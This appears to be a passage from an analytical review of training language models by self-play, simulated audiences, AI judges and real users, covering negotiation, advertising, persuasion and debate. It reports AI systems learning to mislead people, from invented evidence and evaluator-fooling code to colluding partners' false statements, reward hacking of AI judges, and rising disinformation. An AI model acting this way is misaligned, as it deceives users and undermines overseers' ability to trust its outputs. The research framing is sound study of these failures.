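Training with several different partners barely raised the agent's success rate in a second task that Wang and colleagues tested, even though a trick that works on only one partner gets less reward in such training. In this task, a sales agent phones customers and asks to add them as contacts on the messaging app WeChat. GPT-5.5 played 500 test customers, and each agent called every customer three times. The share of customers who agreed at least once was 63% before reinforcement learning and 64% after training with a pool of three fixed models. It was 79% or 85% after training with a single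 fixed partner, depending on the partner, and 90% after training with a partner that was also learning.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the lessons from the three partners interfered with one another, but they didn't test this. Their result is a single failure with one pool of partners, and a different mix or a longer run might have worked, but it does show that a trainer can't count on variety alone.

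In *self-play*, a policy trains against itself, or against a partner that learns alongside it. The opponent improves as the policy does, so a trick may stop working once the opponent learns to resist it. But if styles beat one another in a circle, a policy can keep adapting to its latest opponent and lose its ability to beat earlier ones. Trainers therefore often keep old versions as additional opponents. Wang and colleagues did this, and also updated the simulated customer less often than the sales agent. When they removed both measures, the agent's reward collapsed after about 25 steps and the agent began repeating stock phrases.

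Two learners can also help each other score well without doing the task. When Wang and colleagues gave the sales agent and the customer the same reward, the two developed habits that raised it, but only 38% of test customers agreed to a contact. The rate of false statements about the customer's details rose from 8.5% to 24%. Giving the two sides separate rewards prevented this.

Self-play also makes progress harder to measure. The successful sales agent's results against one fixed simulated customer rose early in training and then fell, even though the finished agent did best with the test customers. A trainer who relied on that customer might have stopped training too soon.

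Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that, in two negotiation games, no choice of training opponents can produce a policy that is best against every opponent. The reason is clearest in an extreme case, where each of a million sellers gives in only after reading one particular sentence, which is different for each seller. Any policy must use at least one of those sentences with a probability of a millionth or less, so it gets almost nothing from the seller who responds only to that sentence. Real sellers are much less peculiar, and the proof doesn't show how much a good general policy loses in practice.

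Liu, Wang and colleagues also argue that self-play which aims for safety against the worst possible opponent can be too cautious against ordinary ones. They propose adapting during use instead. A second model learns to imitate the opponent from earlier talks, and the negotiator tries out five possible moves against the imitation before choosing one. Across three language models and four settings, this method gave the largest average gain of those tested in 11 of 12 comparisons, although some margins were small. The method requires repeated dealings with the same opponent, which a home buyer doesn't have.

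### Rivals for the same deal

A negotiator may also compete with others on its own side, since a seller can accept only one of several buyers. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), who work for a freight technology company, built a simulated market where shippers hire carriers to move goods. Nine negotiating programs played on each side, and every shipper bargained with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired them, with shippers preferring low rates and carriers preferring high ones.

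One program was trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, against five kinds of opponent but never alongside a competitor for the same deal. As a carrier, it found a shipper 62% of the time when there were as many carriers as shippers, but only 16% of the time when nine carriers competed for seven shippers. It had learned to hold out for a good rate in negotiations where the shipper could not go to another carrier.

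The lack of rivals in training may not be the whole explanation. A program that searched for good offers without any training fell from 69% to 23%, while two simple rule-based programs stayed at about 90% without having trained against rivals. One of those found a shipper 94% of the time when shippers were scarce, which would have ranked it first if only matches were rewarded, but it lost an average of $62 relative to the route's reference price.

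A second reinforcement-learning program did train against one or two rivals, and it found a shipper 92% of the time in the same market. But it earned an average of $36 per negotiation, while the program that found one 16% of the time earned $41. That difference is well within the margin of error. As a shipper in the balanced market, it earned $788 on average, while the other eight programs earned $1,039 to $1,125. Its opening offers were close to the most it could pay, and carriers accepted them at once.

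de Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to an input that describes how the program's other negotiations are going. In training, the program had only one negotiation at a time, so the input never changed. In the tournament it had several, but the software held the input at its training value. The program therefore couldn't learn in training, or see in the tournament, that it had other carriers to turn to.

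The number of rivals may also have mattered. In training, the program and its rivals always competed for a single counterparty, which makes generous offers sensible. In the tournament, it rose from last to fifth among the shippers when carriers were scarce, the market most like its training. Retraining with a working input and a varied number of counterparties would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the program had learned to bargain in a situation different from the one it later faced.

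### Whether winning shows understanding

A policy that beats an opponent may have learned what the opponent wants, or it may have learned a habit that works against it. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, distinguished these possibilities using a 50-round game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players pick one of two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected and the probability of each choice it could make.

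One policy trained by reinforcement learning scored +38 as seeker and +33 as hider against a program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. Against GPT-5.4, it scored −9 and −18. The program's habit is easy to exploit, and success against it did not predict success against a more capable opponent. The researchers had no scores from before this training, so the results don't show how much of the difference training caused.

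Better play didn't require accurate forecasts either. Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy good choices and to write out its analysis of the opponent. It then scored higher against an opponent that reasons about how other players learn. But its forecasts on recorded games had an average squared error of 0.13, worse than the 0.05 from always answering 50%. In this game, a player only needs to know which choice is more likely, so forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move.

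When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what its opponent expected the other player to do, the rate at which it made the best choice rose from 67% to 96%, over 54 decisions. GPT-5.4 had trouble working out this expectation itself. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50%.

*EpiAgent* (2026) applies a similar test to bargaining. A small language model trained by self-play in which each side had one of three hidden bargaining styles. Before every move, the model guessed the other side's style, and it learned from how well the guess predicted the next reply. After training, the researchers replaced its guesses with random styles or the true one:

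| Information about the opponent's style | Reward in first role | Reward in second role |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The model's own guess | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| True | 0.20 | 0.51 |

In the first role, almost all of the reward depended on understanding the opponent. In the second, the model kept about 80% of its best reward while acting on a random guess. A trainer who saw only the rewards would have concluded that the model performed better in the second role, although understanding the opponent contributed less there.

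Knowing what the other side wants may not be enough when a deal covers several issues. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about their partner's preferences. The models took it into account early and accurately, but they often made concessions without getting enough in return, and the information didn't reliably improve their results. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. If other sellers respond to opening offers in the same way, a buyer that has learned to start at $10 can get better prices without understanding the sellers.

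## Training on the verdicts of simulated judges and audiences

A negotiator has to win over the other side, but in advertising, elections and litigation, a third party chooses between competing messages. A developer can also use a language model to simulate that third party. The policy then learns to say whatever wins over the simulated audience, including false claims the audience can't check.

### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

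El and Zou tested how such training affects honesty. Their models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source text, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. They saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against the source.

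El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning that produced it, and the trainer discards the other message. *Text feedback* does the same but also teaches the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 audience members. Those thoughts might show which parts of a message helped and which hurt.

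GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harmful content. In the table, the two win rates are for rejection fine-tuning and text feedback, in that order, against the model before training:

| Task and model | Win rates | Type of content | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
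| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | | Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
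| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten rows, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the training brought almost no extra sales. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose 189% with text feedback, from about 17 posts to 49.

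The paper's summary reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The summary's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

The tests for harm are also narrow. A message counts as disinformation if it contains a number that the source doesn't, so a false claim without a number passes. The populism test looks for phrases such as "take back", which some voters would consider legitimate politics. When El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand, they agreed with 88.

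### Why disinformation can rise or fall

Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. Suppose a share h of messages contain an invented number, and such a message beats a clean one with probability q. If the trainer keeps the winner of each pair, the share of the training examples with an invented number is

$$h^2+2h(1-h)q$$

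This is more than h if invented numbers help a message win (q above 0.5) and less than h if they hurt its chances. Llama's invented numbers may have put the audience off.

Selection alone doesn't easily explain the size of Qwen's increase. With h at 1.66%, invented numbers would appear in 2.0% of winning posts if posts containing them won 60% of the time, and in 3.3% if they always won. After training, the actual shares were 4.0% and 4.8%. Some of the excess may be chance, but one of El and Zou's examples suggests another cause. In posts about a bombing in Pakistan, the untrained model gave no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning, it correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and after text feedback it reported 80. A model that learns to include more figures will probably get more of them wrong, even if the audience never preferred the wrong ones.

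Text feedback did not remove the harm. Compared with rejection fine-tuning, it produced more harmful content in six of the ten rows, less in three and the same amount in one. The simulated audience that made the choices also gave the reasons for them, and it could explain why a claim was attractive but had no way to tell whether it was false. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish such claims because they have outside knowledge.

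El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models won about as often as before, or more often. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose for both models with both methods. But some of the harms depended on who was in the audience. With this audience, disinformation in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

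Real people also preferred pitches from Llama trained with text feedback to those from the untrained model, in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou treat the choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people judging pitches for 49 products, so the result is less certain than their significance test implies. Nobody received a product, so the choices show only which pitch people found more attractive, not whether they would have complained about the product later.

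Other experiments found a weaker link between competition and deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of GRPO towards a business goal raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The run was short, so longer training might have had a larger effect. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had AI agents bid against one another for work. Telling the agents they could deceive made them lie more but didn't help them win. In one group of strong models, the win rate was 80% when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it.

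### The same rubric with different judges

An AI judge has less freedom when it applies a rubric than when it chooses which message it prefers, but judges can still apply the same rubric differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical questions using GRPO, with eight attempts per question. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge gave each answer one overall rating. They ran the training with each of five judges and kept everything else the same.

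They then tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The model scored 0.257 before training. After training, scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the training judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. Qwen3-4B, a version of the model tuned by its developer, scored 0.307, so whether the new training beat the developer's depended on the judge.

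GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, which could favour the model it had trained. Liu, Harrington and colleagues therefore had GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, grade the same answers. They included a model trained with GPT-4o and two trained with pairs of judges:

| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
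| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o | 0.335 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping disputed answers | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, dropping disputed answers | 0.364 | 0.355 |

GPT-4o-mini gave the first three models equal scores. Under the new grader, the two trained with OpenAI judges lost three and five points, while the one trained with DeepSeek lost less than one. Katoch and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-4, which favoured chatbots from its own provider when comparing them with others. A trainer who tests a policy with a model related to its training judge may therefore mistake learning the judge's preferences for improvement.

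Training with some judges also made answers longer. In a test on 1,000 of the questions, 97% of answers from the model trained with gpt-oss-120b reached a limit of 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini had a milder version of the problem, and a length penalty cut its average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 while its score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

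### Averaging judges and dropping disputed answers

Averaging several judges is the obvious remedy, as in the earlier example where a panel of ten diluted one judge's dislike of long briefs, but it worked poorly with only two. Training on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings gave a score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge's ratings alone.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues added two corrections. The first gives more weight to a judge that is sure of its rating. Instead of reading only the number that the judge writes, from 1 to 5, the method reads the probability that the judge gives to each number. From these it calculates the average rating E and the variance, and then the combined reward:

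$$r=\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_jE_j}{\sum_j c_j},\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

Suppose one judge is certain that an answer deserves a 4, and another is evenly split between 2 and 4. Their averages are 4 and 3, their variances are 0 and 1, and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, instead of the 3.5 that equal weights would give, and the reward is 0.73.

The second correction drops an answer from training if the judges' ratings are more than 1.2 points apart. It replaces the answer's reward with its group's average, so the answer's GRPO score is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Dropping disputed answers raised the score for Gemini and DeepSeek from 0.307 to 0.347. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting alone gave 0.330, and both corrections together gave 0.364, the best result.

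These gains are uncertain. When the researchers raised the threshold for Gemini and DeepSeek from 1.2 points to 1.4, the score on the 1,000-question test fell from 0.330 to 0.273. That is worse than the 0.314 from dropping nothing, even though the looser threshold dropped only 2% of answers. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to do so much damage, so luck in individual training runs probably plays a large part. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench cover only the choice of questions, not differences between training runs. Luck could also account for some of the gap between the five judges.

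The evidence from science questions with known answers is better in this respect because the researchers averaged five training runs for each judge. Accuracy still varied with the training judge, from 34.5% to 40.6%. Training with the best pair of judges gave 41.2%, which was not significantly better than training with the best single judge.

Dropping answers that the judges disagree on can also discard a correct low rating. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say they should not, but the model said that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5 and a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96, so the method ignored the answer when it should have penalised it. In four such runs, the method dropped about a quarter of answers because the two judges disagreed too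 much, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Most of the disagreement therefore came from one judge's leniency, and a trainer could have learned more by checking a few disputed answers by hand.

### Preferences from people who ask different questions

When developers train a reward model on the choices of chatbot users, the users have usually written the questions themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a form of confounding that results. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions and prefer answers full of technical terms. Other users ask simpler questions and may want plain language. Because the user's expertise affects both the question and the choice, a reward model may learn that technical language suits specialised questions, whoever asks them. A patient who asks about a rare disease would then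 get an answer written for a doctor.

Sampling the answers at random makes the comparison fair for the person who asked, but that person's choice may still be a poor guide to what someone else asking the same question would want.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on a well-known set of preference data with two parts. In one, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which one was more harmless. Other researchers had added artificial labels that judged each part by the other aim, so it was possible to vary how often the type of question matched the judge's aim. The table shows how accurately three reward models predicted choices when the two did not match, where guessing would be right 50% of the time:

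| Share of training examples where question and aim match | Basic model | Separate outputs for each aim | Separate outputs and an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When question and aim matched, the last model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.4% as the training data became more confounded. A developer who tested it only on data like its training data would have thought it was improving and missed the problem.

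The proposed fix uses a shared network to turn each question and answer into a set of features, which separate outputs then score for helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the *adversary*, learns to predict the judge's aim from these features, and training rewards the shared network when the adversary fails. This pushes the shared network to discard clues about the type of question while keeping what is useful for scoring the answer. When the judge's aim matched the type of question in 90% of examples, the adversary added 2.6 percentage points. When they matched in every example, the adversary didn't help, because the data contained no examples of someone judging the other type of question.

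The method also requires data on each person's aim, which real chatbots usually don't record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend that developers collecting data assign questions to people at random, ask them to explain their choices, and show them pairs of answers that differ in one respect. Explanations are more useful here than in El and Zou's experiment because they only have to show what the person wanted, not whether the answer was true.

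Qualities of the answers can be confounded too. If truthful answers usually also follow the user's instructions, people's choices say little about which of the two they value. Only pairs in which one answer is better on the first quality and worse on the second can separate them. If both qualities follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

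The share of conflicting pairs is 50% when the qualities are unrelated, but 14% when their correlation is 0.9. In an experiment with these two qualities, raising the correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9 cut a reward model's accuracy on the conflicting pairs from 64.5% to 57.8%. Its accuracy on pairs like those in training fell by less than two points. A reward model could confuse being right with sounding right in the same way, since the two usually go together.

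### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences separates the two. The model wrote code for programming problems and answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Two of the three training rewards came from models of human preferences, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming reward checked only whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

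Real people then judged the outputs, with three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program:

| Training reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were barely more correct. The trained models made up more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator.

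Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often, so the original reward had caused the problem. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and most people can't read that much in three minutes. But a busy judge or shopper may spend no more time than that on a brief or an advertisement.

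### When an opponent informs the judge

In that experiment, each model argued alone. *Debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise more capable AI, adds an opponent who argues for the other answer. The hope is that a judge can recognise a flaw once the opponent points it out.

In early experiments, short debates did not make human judges more accurate on passage questions, but in later experiments judges did better with longer debates than with a single adviser. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win could also make the judge more accurate. It used the same set of passage questions as Wen and colleagues. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended different answers, in two speeches each. Both were given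 the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted.

The reward was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, whether or not the answer was right. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Training favoured the speech that led to higher confidence on average. This branching is practical because a debater speaks only twice, so there are four endings to compare.

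Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the reward was never based on the correct answer. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. The judge accepted that model's answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

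Training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in the debater's speeches. After its own training, the lone persuader repeated itself and quoted less, though the drop in quotation was barely significant. When the researchers replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the win rates of different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier ones. The correlation for the lone persuader was 0.51, which suggests that it had adapted much more to the original judge.

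Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from comparing the evidence for both answers, and little from direct rebuttal. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one side, 75% after reading two one-sided arguments written independently of each other, and 77% after a debate.

El and Zou's audience also compared two messages, but both promoted the same product or candidate, or reported the same story. Neither message gave the audience a reason to doubt the other, and the audience couldn't see the source. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, the two sides made incompatible claims, so each had a reason to quote evidence against the other's claim. Litigation is similar in this respect, and a market can be too if rivals have the means and motive to expose one another's false claims.

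*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) extended the result beyond reading comprehension by training a large model on difficult mathematics problems, with a fixed AI judge deciding the reward. Debate made the judge harder to exploit and led to higher accuracy than ordinary training, and the advantage lasted through many further training steps. When the judge was weaker, the model trained the ordinary way began exploiting it very quickly, while an extra round of debate made up for the judge's weakness. The researchers think debaters will probably still learn to exploit the judge unless the trainer restricts them, so they limited speeches to 150 words.

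The success of debate also depends on whether the judge will change its mind. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit even for weak judges, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that weaker models, unlike people, fail to correct their judgments. The second paper also cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. A jury of different judges may reduce this risk.

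## Tests with real buyers, voters and users

El and Zou trained models on the choices of simulated customers, while Meta, Facebook's parent company, has trained one on the choices of real people. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types some text, the model suggests other versions, and the advertiser can run up to five. Facebook users who see the advertisement then decide whether to click on it.

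### Comparing versions of the same advertisement

Comparing click rates between different advertisements would be badly confounded by factors such as how well known the brand is. A famous shoe brand might get clicks from 5% of viewers with dull text, while an unknown bookshop gets 1% with excellent text. A model trained on those figures would learn to copy the dull text.

To train AdLlama, a model that writes ad text, Meta used records from advertisers who had tried several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. In each pair of texts, the one with the higher click rate counted as the winner, and a Bradley–Terry reward model learned to predict the winners. A brand's fame raises the click rates of both texts, so its effect cancels out when they are compared, as a case's difficulty does in GRPO. Meta then trained AdLlama on the reward model's scores, with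 a penalty for long texts.

These comparisons still aren't a true experiment. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, and it may not show every version to the same mix of people. A text shown mostly to keen shoppers would look more effective than it is.

In the live test, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Over ten weeks in early 2024, advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be very small.

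Some of the increase in click rate may not come from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran an average of 19.9 versions, compared with 16.8 in the other group, for about the same number of advertisements. The delivery system therefore had more versions to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

### Whether clicks measure quality

Jiang and colleagues say that the true goal is usually a purchase, but that they used clicks because purchases are too rare. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 6.7% improvement in a click rate of 3.1% takes about 113,000 views of each version. If one viewer in a thousand buys something, detecting the same improvement in purchases takes about 3.6 million.

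Training on clicks can reward the wrong text. An advertisement that hides a high price may get more clicks but fewer sales. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and the number of advertisements, so their test can't show whether advertisers sold more or whether customers were happy with what they bought.

Clicks and later results can rise together. In a live test of a property-search system, *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports 5.3% more clicks and 4.8% more scheduled visits. But a system trained to get clicks is rewarded for raising them even when later results don't improve. Training on sales themselves is more practical when each sale is large. *SalesLoop* (2026) used reinforcement learning to rank potential customers for sales staff who sell expensive durable goods. In a 160-day live test, sales rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another, although the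 4.7% rise was only just statistically significant. The system chose whom to contact, so its results are only weak evidence about training a model to persuade.

### How well a simulated audience predicts a real one

In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested simulated readers against real clicks. They used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. The test set had 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates.

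Jung and An asked an 8-billion-parameter model which headline it would click. It picked the real winner 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. After training on earlier Upworthy clicks, the small model was right 86.5% of the time. A simple classifier trained on those clicks reached about 75%, slightly better than Opus.

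The untrained small model systematically favoured headlines with questions, even though questions reduced clicks. In one test, 0.27% of viewers clicked a headline ending in a question, while 1.20% clicked a plain statement. Both the small model and Opus chose the question. A policy trained on the small model's choices would learn to write more headlines with questions.

This is consistent with the close match El and Zou found between real and simulated preferences. A simulated audience can correctly predict which of two models people prefer overall but still be wrong about many individual messages, which are what training depends on.

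Training on real behaviour has limits too. Jung and An trained their model on one site's readers and tested it on the same site. In a separate test on news clicks, this kind of training did no better than asking a model that had the reader's history. No text-only method did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

### Selling to visitors on real websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest of these field tests. Javo, a sales agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B, learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of its training compared pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred message was the one followed by progress, such as a booking, rather than by the customer stalling or leaving. This comparison is vulnerable to confounding, because any message looks effective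 when the customer has already decided to buy. Matching the conversations removes only the differences that show in the text.

The field test avoids that problem by assigning whole agents at random. Between May and September 2026, 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites got either Javo, no agent or an agent based on GPT-5.2. Some sites also assigned some visitors to a human. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of sales, bookings and enquiries was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's and about the same as that of human staff.

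Unlike Meta's test, this one also measured harm. Customers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, and they made slightly fewer complaints with Javo. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% for the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo's training included examples that taught it not to invent discounts or product features. A version trained without those examples scored slightly higher with a simulated buyer (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01) but succeeded less often on a test of customer service under store rules (58% instead of 73%).

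The results warrant caution because Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no public registration or independent statistical review. The size of Javo's advantage is also hard to explain. Its revenue per visitor was 16.9% above the GPT-5.2 agent's, while the study had predicted a gain of 1% to 4%. Visitors who never opened the chat saw the same thing in both groups, so the 8% who opened it must account for the whole difference. If their orders were the same size with both agents, they would have to provide about 78% of all revenue, but the study's planning assumptions put their share of sales at about 29%. Together, the revenue figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent did about 6% worse than no agent.

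Tannenbaum also notes that on one sales benchmark, models' scores with two different buyer simulators had a correlation of only 0.24. A developer could pick a different best model just by changing the simulator.

### Bargaining with a stronger or weaker agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much the strength of each side's agent affects a price, though it involved no training. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. AI agents then bargained for them without consulting them again. In the main market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

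Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, including the main one, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same item could sell in several runs with different models buying and selling it, so Anthropic could separate the model's effect on the price from the item's value.

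For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The estimates cover only completed deals, and they would be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

If price were the reward, a buyer would lose about as much by facing Opus instead of Haiku as it would gain by being Opus instead of Haiku. The trained buyer's rewards in the simulated negotiations depended on the opponent in the same way.

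People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to show that the model made no difference to them. People also exchanged goods only from the main market, so they never had to live with the deals from the mixed ones. Even so, a trainer who used clients' ratings as the reward would have had almost no signal about which agent got better prices.

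### Training for political persuasion

Elections give too few results to train on, so researchers measure changes in opinion instead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions, and compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

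Researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. The first was to train the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second was to use a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. Like reinforcement learning, this favors replies that the reward model scores highly, but it leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged.

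| Method | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

The smaller of the two open models (8 billion parameters) moved opinions by about 6 points without the reward model. With it, the model moved them by about 9 points and was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike.

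The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. The most persuasive models and instructions produced the most factual claims, and a model that makes more claims can get more of them wrong. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Saying more may also have made some of El and Zou's social media posts less accurate.

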